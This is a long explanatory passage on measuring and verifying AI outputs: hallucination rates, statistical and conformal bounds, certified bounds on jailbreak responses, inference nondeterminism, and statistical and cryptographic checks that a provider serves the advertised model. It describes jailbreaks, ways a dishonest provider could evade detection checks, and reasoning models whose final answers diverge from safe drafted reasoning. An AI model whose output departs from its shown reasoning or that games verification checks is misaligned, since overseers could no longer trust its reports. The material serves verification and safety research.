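In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version without the questions that had become too easy. On its results page, the lowest rate of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right is 4%, which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon both achieve at certain effort settings. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, or about 57% of the ones it didn't get right. In November, Artificial Analysis reported a similar rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence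 Index*.

A high rate doesn't necessarily make a model the worse choice. Suppose another model knows only half the answers but guesses on 4% of the rest. Out of 100 questions, it gets 50 right and 2 wrong. Fable gets 29 more right and 10 more wrong, which is a good trade for someone drafting quiz questions but possibly a terrible one for a pharmacist. The net score gives right and wrong answers equal and opposite weight, so users with other priorities would need to recalculate it with different weights.

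Hallucination rates from different tests aren't comparable, and even a single developer's figure for a model can change. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's September launch page for GPT-6 Astra. The model's reported hallucination rate was 4.2% in the first copies and 2% a few hours later. The figure for its predecessor fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates.

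### What a clean test proves

Suppose the refund agent completes 300 test runs without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of this happening is

(1 − p)^300

For p = 1%, that is about 0.05. An agent that fails at least 1% of the time would pass the test at most about one time in twenty, so passing puts an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. For n clean runs, the bound is roughly 3/n, because e^(−3) is about 0.05.

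Under this rule, testing quickly becomes impractical. A bound of one in a million on the failure rate takes about three million clean runs. The accuracy levels in *New Paper* would take between 3,000 and 300,000. Rabanser and colleagues mention the aviation target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would require one aircraft to fly for about 340,000 years without such a failure.

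A single failure in the 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%. The shop can't validly lower it by fixing the fault and counting only the successful runs, or by testing new versions until one passes. If twenty versions each fail 1% of the time, the chance that at least one completes 300 runs without a failure is about 63%.

Trials can also easily fail to be independent. If the agent gives the same result every time it sees a request, running 30 requests ten times each provides only 30 independent trials, not 300, and the bound is close to 10%. For the bound to hold, the requests also have to be a random sample of what customers will ask, and the agent has to behave in use as it did in the test, an assumption that a later section examines.

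Pan and colleagues show that assuming events are independent can make a trend look stronger than it is. They analysed companies' reports of disengagements, or exits from self-driving mode, during public-road tests in California from December 2017 to November 2019. When disengagements were treated as independent events, Waymo's rate per mile appeared to be falling, with a slope 1.9 standard errors below zero. But the monthly counts had about twice the variance that independent events would have. Correcting for this left the slope only 1.3 standard errors below zero, too little to distinguish from no trend. The analysis was possible only because the companies had recorded their mileage. Pan and colleagues point out that many collections of AI incidents have no such denominator, so their counts can't be turned into rates.

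### Conformal prediction

The clean-test bound applies to a system's overall failure rate. Conformal prediction gives a guarantee for individual predictions by letting a model give several possible answers when it is unsure. Suppose the shop has a model that sorts messages into refunds, exchanges, deliveries and complaints, and wants the model's answer to include the correct label at least 90% of the time.

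1. Staff label 99 messages that the model has not seen before.
2. For each message, the shop calculates a score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high score means that the correct label came as a surprise.
3. The shop sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold. The position comes from (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.
4. For a new message, the shop calculates the score that each label would have if it were correct, and keeps the labels whose score is no higher than the threshold.

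If the threshold is 0.8, the answer includes every label with a probability of at least 0.2. For a message that the model rates as 55% refund, 30% exchange, 10% delivery and 5% complaint, the answer is "refund or exchange", and the agent can ask the customer which one they mean.

The proof ranks the new message's true score together with the other 99. If all 100 messages come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to have any rank. It is therefore among the 90 smallest with probability 90%, and in that case the correct label stays. Ties can only raise this probability. The argument doesn't require the model to be good or its probabilities to be accurate, but a poor model produces long lists of labels.

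The argument requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 messages was equally likely. This holds for independent messages from an unchanging population, but not if the returns policy changes partway through or if a sender has worked out how to fool the model.

The 90% is also an average over messages. If a tenth of the shop's customers write in Welsh, the model could miss the correct label for all of them, never miss it in English, and still meet the guarantee. The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets too, so the true coverage with one particular set of 99 messages may differ from it, typically by no more than about three percentage points.

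Free text has too many possible answers to list, but a variant of the method can remove doubtful claims from an answer. Staff check 99 answers claim by claim, and each answer's score is the model's highest confidence in any false claim, or zero if every claim is true. The 90th smallest score is again the threshold. If the shop deletes every claim in a new answer with confidence at or below the threshold, there is at least a 90% chance that no false claims remain. Sometimes this deletes the whole answer, which counts as a success. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs* (2026) is about when a generalization of the method, which limits an average loss instead of a miss rate, works for language models.

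### Bounds on a language model's responses

LLMCert-C, a method from *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (2024), asks a language model questions and uses the counts of right and wrong answers to calculate an interval for the probability that it answers correctly. The questions must be drawn at random from a precisely defined distribution. If the model answers 225 of 250 questions correctly, for example, the 95% interval runs from about 86% to 93%. The method needs only questions and answers, so outsiders can use it on a model they reach over the internet.

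*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents LLMCert-B, which does the same for sets of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. It estimates how often a model meets a fairness requirement that compares several runs, whereas a proof would have to show that the model always meets it.

An average over prompts can hide large differences between them. *Lumos* (2025) separately bounds the probability of a safe response for each of ten requests to a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each request combined with 50 jailbreaks (texts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). The probability was at least 54% for seven of the requests and at most 21% for the other three.

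Access to the model itself allows better estimates than sampling, because a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to compute bounds that are certain for a given prompt. Its program builds a tree of possible responses and, at each step, takes the most probable unresolved branch. If the response on that branch is unfinished, the program runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. If it is finished, a checker tests whether it satisfies the property.

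In their toy example, a user asks for a command that lists all files, and a response violates the property if it contains a dangerous term such as "rm", the command for deleting files. After eight runs of the model, the tree contains the following:

| Response | Probability | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ls -la | 0.30 | Satisfies |
| ls | 0.18 | Satisfies |
| echo ~ | 0.10 | Satisfies |
| rm -rf /home | 0.09 | Violates |
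| Everything else | 0.33 | Unresolved |

The probability of an acceptable response is at least 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.58 and at most 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. More runs of the model would narrow the gap between these bounds, which hold whenever the program stops. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of exploration resolves all branches above a given probability in fewer runs.

BEAVER was tested on five models with downloadable weights. A prompt counted as risky if the probability of an acceptable response was below 90%. One task combined openings that invite toxic continuations with jailbreaks. For Llama-3.3-70B, BEAVER certified 279 of 300 such prompts as risky, while a method that sampled whole responses certified 34 with the same maximum number of runs. Sampling is wasteful because it generates every token anew for each response, and duplicate responses add no information.

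The bounds also revealed a problem with judging a model by its written reasoning. In a test on secure programming, Wadhwa and colleagues found that one reasoning model gave a risky final answer in 22% of the cases where the code drafted in its reasoning was safe, and another did so in 49%.

BEAVER's guarantee is narrow. The responses in these tests were at most 32 tokens long, and longer responses require more computation. The bounds apply to one setting of the model, at temperature 1, and a response counts as "toxic" if a trained classifier scores it that way. Unlikely responses can also add up to a large share of the probability, as the unresolved third in the toy example shows. To prove that harmful responses have a probability below one in a million, the program would have to resolve all but a millionth of the total probability.

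*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) puts a lower bound on the probability of rare harms. Sampling usually turns up no harmful response, so the lower bound it gives is zero. Nazeri and colleagues steer the model towards harmful responses and calculate how probable these would have been without steering, which gives a rigorous lower bound above zero. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that such a bound can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

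An upper bound is easier to obtain for a model with a narrow job. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) bounds the probability that a model such as a customer-support bot produces text outside its subject, even when the user tries to make it do so.

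## Making a model run repeatable and checking it by running it again

Statistics about a model are useful only while the provider keeps running that model in the same way. The most direct check is to compare the provider's output with a reference run, but even two honest runs often produce different text. Some researchers have therefore tried to make runs identical, while others have looked for ways to compare runs that are nearly identical.

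### Faults in real services

Anyone can download the weights of Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2, and many companies sell access to it. Moonshot compared these services with its own reference version. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of them reached only 61–72% similarity on rough statistics about how the model called tools, although all were nominally selling the same model.

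Anthropic's service had three overlapping faults in August and September 2025 (InfoQ, 2025). A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, corrupted some answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a few users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. The third fault was a hidden compiler bug, triggered when Anthropic changed how Claude selects tokens. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

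Anthropic attributed all three faults to infrastructure. A commitment to the correct weights wouldn't have exposed them, because the errors were in how the servers used the weights.

### Why the same prompt can give different text

Text can vary even at temperature zero because of how computers add. They store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. With three significant digits, adding 1000, 4 and 4 from left to right gives

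(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000 + 4 = 1000

because 1004 rounds to 1000 each time. Adding the small numbers first gives

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1000 + 8 = 1010

because 1008 rounds to 1010. The example is not far-fetched. BF16, a format in which many models store their weights, has a precision of only two to three decimal digits.

A language model adds up thousands of products for each number it calculates, and a graphics processor (GPU) divides this work among many cores. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay from Thinking Machines Lab, shows that the unpredictable order in which cores finish is not the main reason outputs vary between runs, although people often blame it. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time, because the software combined the partial sums in a fixed order.

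The order of addition changes with the size of the batch, which is the group of requests that a server processes together. In a large batch, each core can calculate whole sums, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores, which changes how the numbers are grouped. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

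Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that repeated runs on unmodified software matched bit for bit when the GPU model, software versions, number format, division of work among GPUs and batch size were the same. The number of other requests in the batch could change the result, but their content never did. The only exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers, whose software let cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finished.

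Rounding differences are tiny and rarely change which token has the highest score, but they can when two tokens almost tie. Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a single change can alter the rest of the output.

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date of May 11, 1918. They first differed on his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The other differences appeared later in the answers.

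Such differences can change a model's answers as well as its wording. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% because the changes nearly cancelled out, so the average score alone would not have revealed them. Accuracy can vary more on harder tasks. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier study in which accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% across 12 combinations of hardware and settings.

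### Batch-invariant kernels

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. It is batch-invariant if the other requests in the batch don't change the order in which it adds numbers for a given request. The simplest way to achieve this is to use the same kernel with the same settings for every batch size, even when a different choice would be faster.

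Attention, the operation in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, needs more care. To combine data from 1,000 earlier tokens, ordinary software might divide them evenly among the free cores, giving each core 250 tokens if four are free and 200 if five are. A batch-invariant kernel instead fixes the size of the pieces. With a size of 256, it always makes three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232, however many cores are free.

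With such kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab needed 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, up from 26. Two weeks later, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for a deterministic mode in SGLang, a popular inference engine (software that runs a trained model for many users). LMSYS still recommended the mode mainly for debugging.

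Making one request repeatable can also slow down others that don't need to be. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), a server handled 11 requests at once. When one of them required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and total throughput fell by 56%.

The slowdown can be greater in larger deployments. Xin and colleagues ran two models on four GPUs each and found that the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular engine, took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. The worst slowdowns occurred when requests arrived faster than the servers could process them. Detent, their own system, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Many fast kernels are batch-invariant by themselves, but the engine switches between kernels as the batch changes. Detent keeps the fast kernels and freezes the values through which the batch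 influences the choice of kernel, six for one model and nine for the other. The frozen values have to suit the traffic. In the worst mismatch Xin and colleagues measured, the model took about four times as long as with the right values.

As of late 2026, the main open engines support repeatable runs, with restrictions. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as a beta. It works on recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware, and its developers have tested it on models as large as DeepSeek-V3. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists three common attention programs that work in deterministic mode, though one of them can't reuse stored results from earlier requests. The Chinese company DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for both training and serving its own model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the performance overhead as "minimal".

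Output can be repeatable at a temperature above zero if the engine generates its random numbers from a seed. The same prompt and seed must then always give the same text, whatever other requests are in the batch. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded outputs changed in all 20 tests in which one other request in the batch used a different sampling method.

### Identical results on different hardware

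Batch-invariant kernels don't make an NVIDIA A100 produce the same results as the newer H100, because successive generations of GPUs add numbers in different ways inside their matrix units. NVIDIA doesn't document the details.

One solution is to avoid those units and prescribe the order of every addition. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a system from the company Gensyn, does this with a library called RepOps. Multiplying two matrices requires many separate sums. RepOps lets the GPU calculate these in parallel but adds the terms of each sum one after another in a fixed order. This made a Llama model with one billion parameters 58% slower on an A100, and one with eight billion 98% slower. On the T4, an older GPU with less memory, the smaller model was 218% slower. RepOps supported only a 32-bit number format and a single GPU.

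With exact repeatability, a client can check work without redoing all of it:

1. The client gives the same task to two providers and accepts the result if they agree.
2. If they disagree, each provider sends hashes of its intermediate results.
3. The client finds the first operation for which the providers agree on the inputs but not on the output.
4. The client repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, and rejects the provider that got it wrong.

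The client gets the right answer if at least one provider is honest. Two providers that collude on the same wrong answer never trigger a dispute.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) avoids the hardware problem by requiring one GPU architecture. The provider signs each request and response and publishes them encrypted. For a limited time, anyone can demand a second run inside a protected area of a processor. The check then compares the two outputs byte by byte, and one honest checker is enough to expose fraud.

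Cooper and colleagues developed faster kernels that add numbers in a fixed order. In seven test multiplications, the results were identical to the last bit on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. The kernels cover a model's linear layers, which account for most of the arithmetic, but not attention. The researchers also traced some apparent differences between GPUs to the date in one Llama model's standard prompt. Tests that ran past midnight gave the model different inputs, which alone made up to 37.6% of the prompts appear to diverge.

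Another approach is to leave the provider's software unchanged and imitate its rounding. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes how to reproduce a GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. Cankaya built an emulator for a whole language model, Qwen3-4B. In a test of its attention stage, all 71 million intermediate values matched the real GPU's. The verifier needs the weights and a record of the GPU model, the software versions, the division of work among GPUs and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes from step to step, so the provider has to log only one extra number per step.

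Emulation is slow, but an inspector can check a random sample instead of every output. If a provider misreports 0.1% of its outputs, 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.999^3200) of catching at least one. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 of a large model's outputs a day would require about three server processors for the arithmetic alone, and at least ten times as many with the overhead of emulation.

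Cankaya considers rival states that have agreed to restrain AI development and want to check on each other. Rounding errors are useful evidence here because the rounding of a data centre's declared work may change if it secretly adds its own work to the batch. Batch-invariant kernels would remove this evidence, so Cankaya suggests that an agreement might require kernels that are not batch-invariant.

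### Token-DiFR: checking runs that almost match

Many clients can't control which kernels a provider uses or get a log of its batch sizes. Karvonen and colleagues designed Token-DiFR for this situation. It checks whether the differences between runs are larger than rounding can explain.

1. The provider and the verifier agree on the weights, the number format, the temperature T, any filters that exclude improbable tokens, and a random seed.
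2. For each new token, the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. The provider uses the seed to generate a random number for each token, multiplies it by T and adds it to the score. It then picks the token with the highest total.
3. The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's complete answer to a trusted copy of the model in a single pass.
4. At each position, the verifier adds the same random numbers to its own scores and finds the token that it would have picked. It then calculates how far the provider's token falls short.
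5. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold calibrated on honest runs.

The random numbers in step 2 follow the Gumbel distribution. A computer can generate one as −ln(−ln u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. This distribution ensures that each token is chosen with exactly the same probability as in ordinary sampling. The text still looks random to a reader, but anyone with the seed can reconstruct the choices. *Sable* derives the seed from a hash so that the provider can't choose it.

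The single pass in step 3 is faster than generating the answer again, often with three to five times the throughput, because a model can process existing text in parallel. The verifier also uses the provider's text as context at every position, so one different token doesn't invalidate the comparison for the rest of the answer.

If v is the token that the verifier would have picked and c is the one that the provider claims, the gap is

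(s(v) + T·g(v)) − (s(c) + T·g(c))

where s is the verifier's score for a token and g is its Gumbel noise. Suppose the shop's agent has written "We can offer you a", T is 1 and the vocabulary has only three tokens:

| Token | Verifier's score | Noise from the seed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| refund | 2.0 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| voucher | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| repair | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The verifier would pick "voucher", although "refund" has the highest score before the noise is added. If the provider also reports "voucher", the gap is 0. If it reports "refund", the gap is 2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2, which a rounding difference might explain. If it reports "repair", the gap is 1.1, which is much more suspicious. If the verifier's filters exclude the reported token, the gap would be infinite, so the verifier caps it.

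In Karvonen and colleagues' data for Qwen3-30B-A3B, fewer than one in 1,000 finite gaps were 1.1 or larger when an honest provider spread the model over four GPUs. More than one in 100 were that large when the provider had compressed the weights to 4 bits each. This compression, called quantization, saves memory and money but can make a model worse.

A single large gap proves little, so the verifier applies the threshold to an average. Suppose that 99% of honest batches of 300 tokens have an average gap below 0.01, and the verifier uses 0.01 as its threshold. An answer with 290 exact matches and ten gaps of 0.5 has an average gap of 5/300, or about 0.017, so it fails.

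### How well Token-DiFR works

When providers were honest, over 98% of their tokens exactly matched the verifier's. With minor faults, the share was often still above 95%, so the verifier needs many tokens to tell them apart. The table shows AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, with honest runs on two types of GPU. AUC is the probability that a random faulty batch scores worse than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

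| Fault | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong random seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored attention data compressed to 8 bits | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

AUC somewhat overstates the detector's performance, because it includes thresholds that would flag many honest providers. When Karvonen and colleagues counted only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches, the figure for 4-bit weights at 300 tokens fell to 0.977, and the detector couldn't detect the temperature change even with 10,000 tokens. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect that change.

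Mismatched equipment can also make larger faults harder to detect. With another inference program, Qwen3-30B-A3B run honestly had an average finite gap of 0.06, slightly above the 0.05 of the model with 4-bit weights. Karvonen and colleagues left this program out of their main honest group. Someone has to decide which differences are acceptable, and a provider whose setup differs in other ways will look dishonest.

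The shared seed makes Token-DiFR hard to fool. A simpler test measures the average probability that the trusted model assigns to the provider's tokens. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that test by lowering the temperature of a compressed model until the average looked right. Token-DiFR still detected the compression because it checks each token against the one the seed should have produced.

They also simulated a fault in token selection by choosing 1% of tokens at random from the two most probable ones. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap did not reveal the fault, but counting only the very largest gaps detected it perfectly at 10,000 tokens. A verifier that doesn't know what fault to expect should therefore calculate several statistics.

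At temperature zero, sampling adds no noise, so nobody needs to share a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this to audit five public services for Llama 3.1 8B, sending each the same 2,000 prompts. Two services, Groq and SiliconFlow, behaved roughly as advertised. The other three differed more from the reference, but two used an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference. The audit therefore showed that the services ran different configurations, but it did not show that their answers were worse. A dishonest provider could also detect temperature-zero requests and run the advertised model only for those.

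### Fingerprints and black-box tests

A provider can make the check much more sensitive by supplying some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers from which it calculates its scores. In TOPLOC, as Karvonen and colleagues describe it, the provider sends the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the final hidden layer. The verifier runs the model over the same text and compares its own activations with these. In Activation-DiFR, the alternative Karvonen and colleagues propose, both parties use a shared random matrix to compress all of a layer's activations into a few numbers, then measure the distance between their results.

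Activations differ slightly even when the chosen tokens match, so every token provides evidence. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. For a given accuracy, it required 25–75% less data than TOPLOC.

Fingerprints show that a text is consistent with the model's calculations, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could write "take 400 mg" itself, run the approved model over those words and send valid fingerprints. This saves no money, because the provider still has to run the full model. Fingerprints are therefore still a good check on a provider that wants to cut costs. They would do little to detect a fault like Anthropic's compiler bug, because token selection happens after the calculations the fingerprints cover.

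Other tests need only ordinary answers from the provider. Model equality testing, from Gao and colleagues, compares answers from the service with answers from a trusted copy of the model. If answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source, the two sources' answers probably follow different distributions. Zhu and colleagues' test compares one answer from the service with about 100 from a trusted copy. If both run the same model, the service's answer is equally likely to have any rank among them, much as in conformal prediction.

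These tests suit outsiders who can't obtain a seed, but they are weaker. Many different texts are consistent with the same distribution, so a provider has room to manipulate its answers. Zhu and colleagues also found that their test couldn't reliably distinguish a model with 8-bit weights from the original, a difference that Token-DiFR detects within a few thousand tokens.

### Limits of a second run

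All of these checks require the verifier to have the weights, except Gao and colleagues' test, which needs only sample answers from a trusted copy. The hospital could check a provider of an open-weight model, but not a company that keeps its weights secret. That company can use the methods to find its own faults, or it can give an auditor access to the weights. The verifier also needs enough computing power to run the model, although random checks reduce the amount of computation. A proof of inference, covered in the next section, needs no second run and can keep the weights secret.

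The verifier also has to know exactly how the provider selects tokens. Many providers speed up their service with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and a large model accepts or rejects them. Karvonen and colleagues outline how a verifier could replay this process if the provider recorded which tokens the large model accepted, but they did not test it.

Statistical checks work best for faults that affect many outputs. A drug dose may be only two or three tokens long, which is far too short for Token-DiFR to provide much evidence about it. Even if thousands of other answers passed, that one dose could still have been substituted. An exact reference run can check a single dose, which is a strong reason to accept the overhead of exact repeatability where individual answers matter.

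A repeatable answer can still be wrong. In tests by Xin and colleagues, SGLang's deterministic mode produced the same text for each mathematics problem at every level of load. In this mode, Qwen3-30B-A3B got the same 84 of the 1,319 problems wrong each time.

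## Proving cryptographically which model produced an output

The hospital cannot rerun a model whose weights the provider keeps secret, but it can check the provider's work with a proof of inference. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights once, then attaches to each output a proof that the committed model computed it. The hospital needs only the commitment and the proof to check the output.

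According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), an answer might not come from the expected model because a routing service substituted a cheaper one or an attacker tampered with the text on its way to the user. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, adds a concern for auditors. Safety tests apply only to the version tested, and a proof could show that customers are getting that version.

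Someone still has to verify which model the commitment corresponds to. If the weights are public, anyone can download them and recompute the commitment. If they are secret, the hospital can tell that the same model answered on Monday and on Friday, but it needs an auditor with access to the weights to confirm that this is the model it approved.

### Turning the model into arithmetic

A typical proof of inference takes five steps:

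1. The provider commits to the weights.
2. It replaces the model's floating-point arithmetic with whole numbers modulo a prime.
3. It proves that each matrix product is correct.
4. It proves the remaining operations, such as softmax, with lookup tables.
5. It replaces the verifier's random questions with hashes, so that the whole proof becomes a file.

The second step changes the model. For example, a weight of 0.37 might become the integer 47, which stands for 47/128. Rounding and token selection also need exact rules, because a proof would fail with the small differences between runs that Token-DiFR allows.

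Working modulo a prime could let a provider report a false result. Modulo 17, for example, 5 × 7 = 35 leaves a remainder of 1, so a provider could report the product as 1 and satisfy the equation. The system therefore has to prove that no intermediate result is large enough to wrap around. *Sable* uses the prime 2^31 − 2^24 + 1, about 2.1 billion. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers stays below about 540 million, so it does not wrap around.

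The integer version of a model differs slightly from the original. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B in *Sable* chose the same most probable token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For FlashProve, a system that Anthropic built with EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, the match was 93.2% and 90.6% on two sets of text. Finished answers can be affected less. With two newer Qwen models, *Sable* scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The provider still has to serve the integer version to its customers, because the proof covers only that version.

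### Freivalds' check

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of matrix products. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a product without repeating the multiplication. Suppose a provider multiplies

A = [[1,2],[3,4]] and B = [[0,1],[1,1]]

and claims that the answer is C = [[2,3],[4,7]]. The client picks a random vector, say r = (5,3), and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

On the left, Br is (3,8), and multiplying that by A gives (19,41). On the right, Cr is also (19,41), so the claim passes. If the provider had claimed a C whose last entry was 8, the right side would be (19,44), and the client would reject the claim.

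Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. The check takes about 50 million because it only multiplies matrices by vectors.

A wrong answer can pass the check by chance. With r = (5,0), the client would have missed the false 8, because r would have multiplied the last column of C by zero. But if the client draws the entries of r at random modulo a prime p, any wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. As with the random check on two files, the provider must commit to C before it learns r. If it knew that r was (5,3), it could change the second row of C to (7,2), since 7 × 5 + 2 × 3 is also 41.

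### Sumcheck

Freivalds' check requires the client to have the matrices A, B and C. In a language model, one of these usually holds secret weights and the others hold intermediate results that nobody wants to transmit. The sumcheck protocol reduces the check to a single value from each matrix.

First, each matrix becomes a polynomial. With rows and columns numbered 0 and 1, the matrices above are

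A(i,k) = 1 + 2i + k

B(k,j) = k + j − kj

C(i,j) = 2 + 2i + j + 2ij

For example, A(1,1) = 4 is the bottom right entry of A. The polynomials also have values at other points, such as i = 5, that correspond to no entry. The rule for multiplying matrices still holds there:

C(i,j) = A(i,0)·B(0,j) + A(i,1)·B(1,j)

The protocol then works as follows:

1. The client picks random values, say i = 5 and j = 3. The claimed C gives C(5,3) = 45, so the provider has to prove that the two terms on the right add up to 45.
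2. The provider sends the polynomial g(k) = A(5,k)·B(k,3), which is 33 − 19k − 2k².
3. The client checks that g(0) + g(1) = 33 + 12 = 45.
4. The client picks another random value, say k = 4, and calculates g(4) = −75.
5. The provider reveals A(5,4) = 15 and B(4,3) = −5. Their product is −75, so the claim passes.

If the provider had claimed a C whose last entry was 8, then C(5,3) would be 60. The provider would have to send a false polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 60, such as 33 − 4k − 2k². At k = 4 this gives −15, while the true product is −75. Two different quadratic polynomials agree for at most two values of k, so checking a random k almost always reveals the false claim.

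The values in step 5 need proof too. If A holds the weights, the provider uses a commitment that lets it prove the committed polynomial's value at one point, here 15 at (5,4), without sending the weights. If B holds the results of the previous layer, its value becomes the claim the provider must prove about that layer. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) describes this chain, known as the GKR protocol after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. The chain starts at the output and works back through the layers to the input, which the client knows.

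For a sum of 4,096 terms, the protocol takes 12 rounds, because each round halves the number of terms. The chance of missing a false claim is at most the sum of the polynomials' degrees divided by the number of possible challenges. With 12 quadratic polynomials and a 31-bit prime, this bound is about one in 90 million. That is too high when a provider can retry in private, so *Sable* draws its challenges from an extended number system with about 2^124 elements.

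### Lookup tables and hashes

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities using exponentials, which are awkward to express with addition and multiplication modulo a prime. Both parties can instead agree on a table of inputs and outputs, and the provider proves that every pair it used is in the table. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables with 65,536 entries, covering inputs from −8 to 8 for the exponentials in softmax. For division, the provider supplies the quotient and proves that multiplying it by the divisor gives the original number.

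*Sable* checks its lookups with sums of fractions. Suppose that a table contains the values 1, 2 and 3, and that the computation used 2, 2 and 3. For a random X, the proof compares

1/(X−2) + 1/(X−2) + 1/(X−3) and 2/(X−2) + 1/(X−3)

The left side has one fraction for each use. The provider states on the right how often it used each table entry. If the provider had used a forbidden value such as 7, the left side would contain 1/(X−7), and no term on the right could match it. The proof uses sumcheck for these sums as well, so the client doesn't have to add the fractions.

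This method has a flaw when the arithmetic is done modulo a prime p, because p copies of 1/(X−7) add up to zero. A provider could avoid detection by using a forbidden value exactly p times. This is possible in practice, since a run of Qwen2.5-32B on 16,384 tokens involves about 700 billion lookups and p is about 2.1 billion. *Sable* prevents this by splitting the lookups into groups of at most 2^30, which is less than p, and giving each group its own counts.

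So far the client has had to send random challenges. In the last step, the Fiat–Shamir transformation, the provider instead computes each challenge as a hash of the claim and all earlier messages. If the provider alters a polynomial to suit the challenge, the challenge changes too. But the provider can now try false messages on its own computers until a hash favours it, so each attempt must have a tiny chance of success. *Sable* gives a bound of 2^−103 on that chance, which means a cheat making a trillion attempts a second would need hundreds of billions of years on average.

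### What one proof covers

A valid proof shows that running the committed weights on the stated input under the agreed rules produces this output, but not that the answer is true. A later section covers proofs that an action obeys a policy, which concern the content of the output.

Systems also differ in how much of an answer they cover. *Sable* proves a whole reply, including the random choice of each token and where the text stops. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the most probable next token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply but checks each one less strictly. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and it accepts a shortened reply as valid. It would therefore be much less useful to a shop that samples its agent's answers at temperature 1 than to one that always takes the most probable token.

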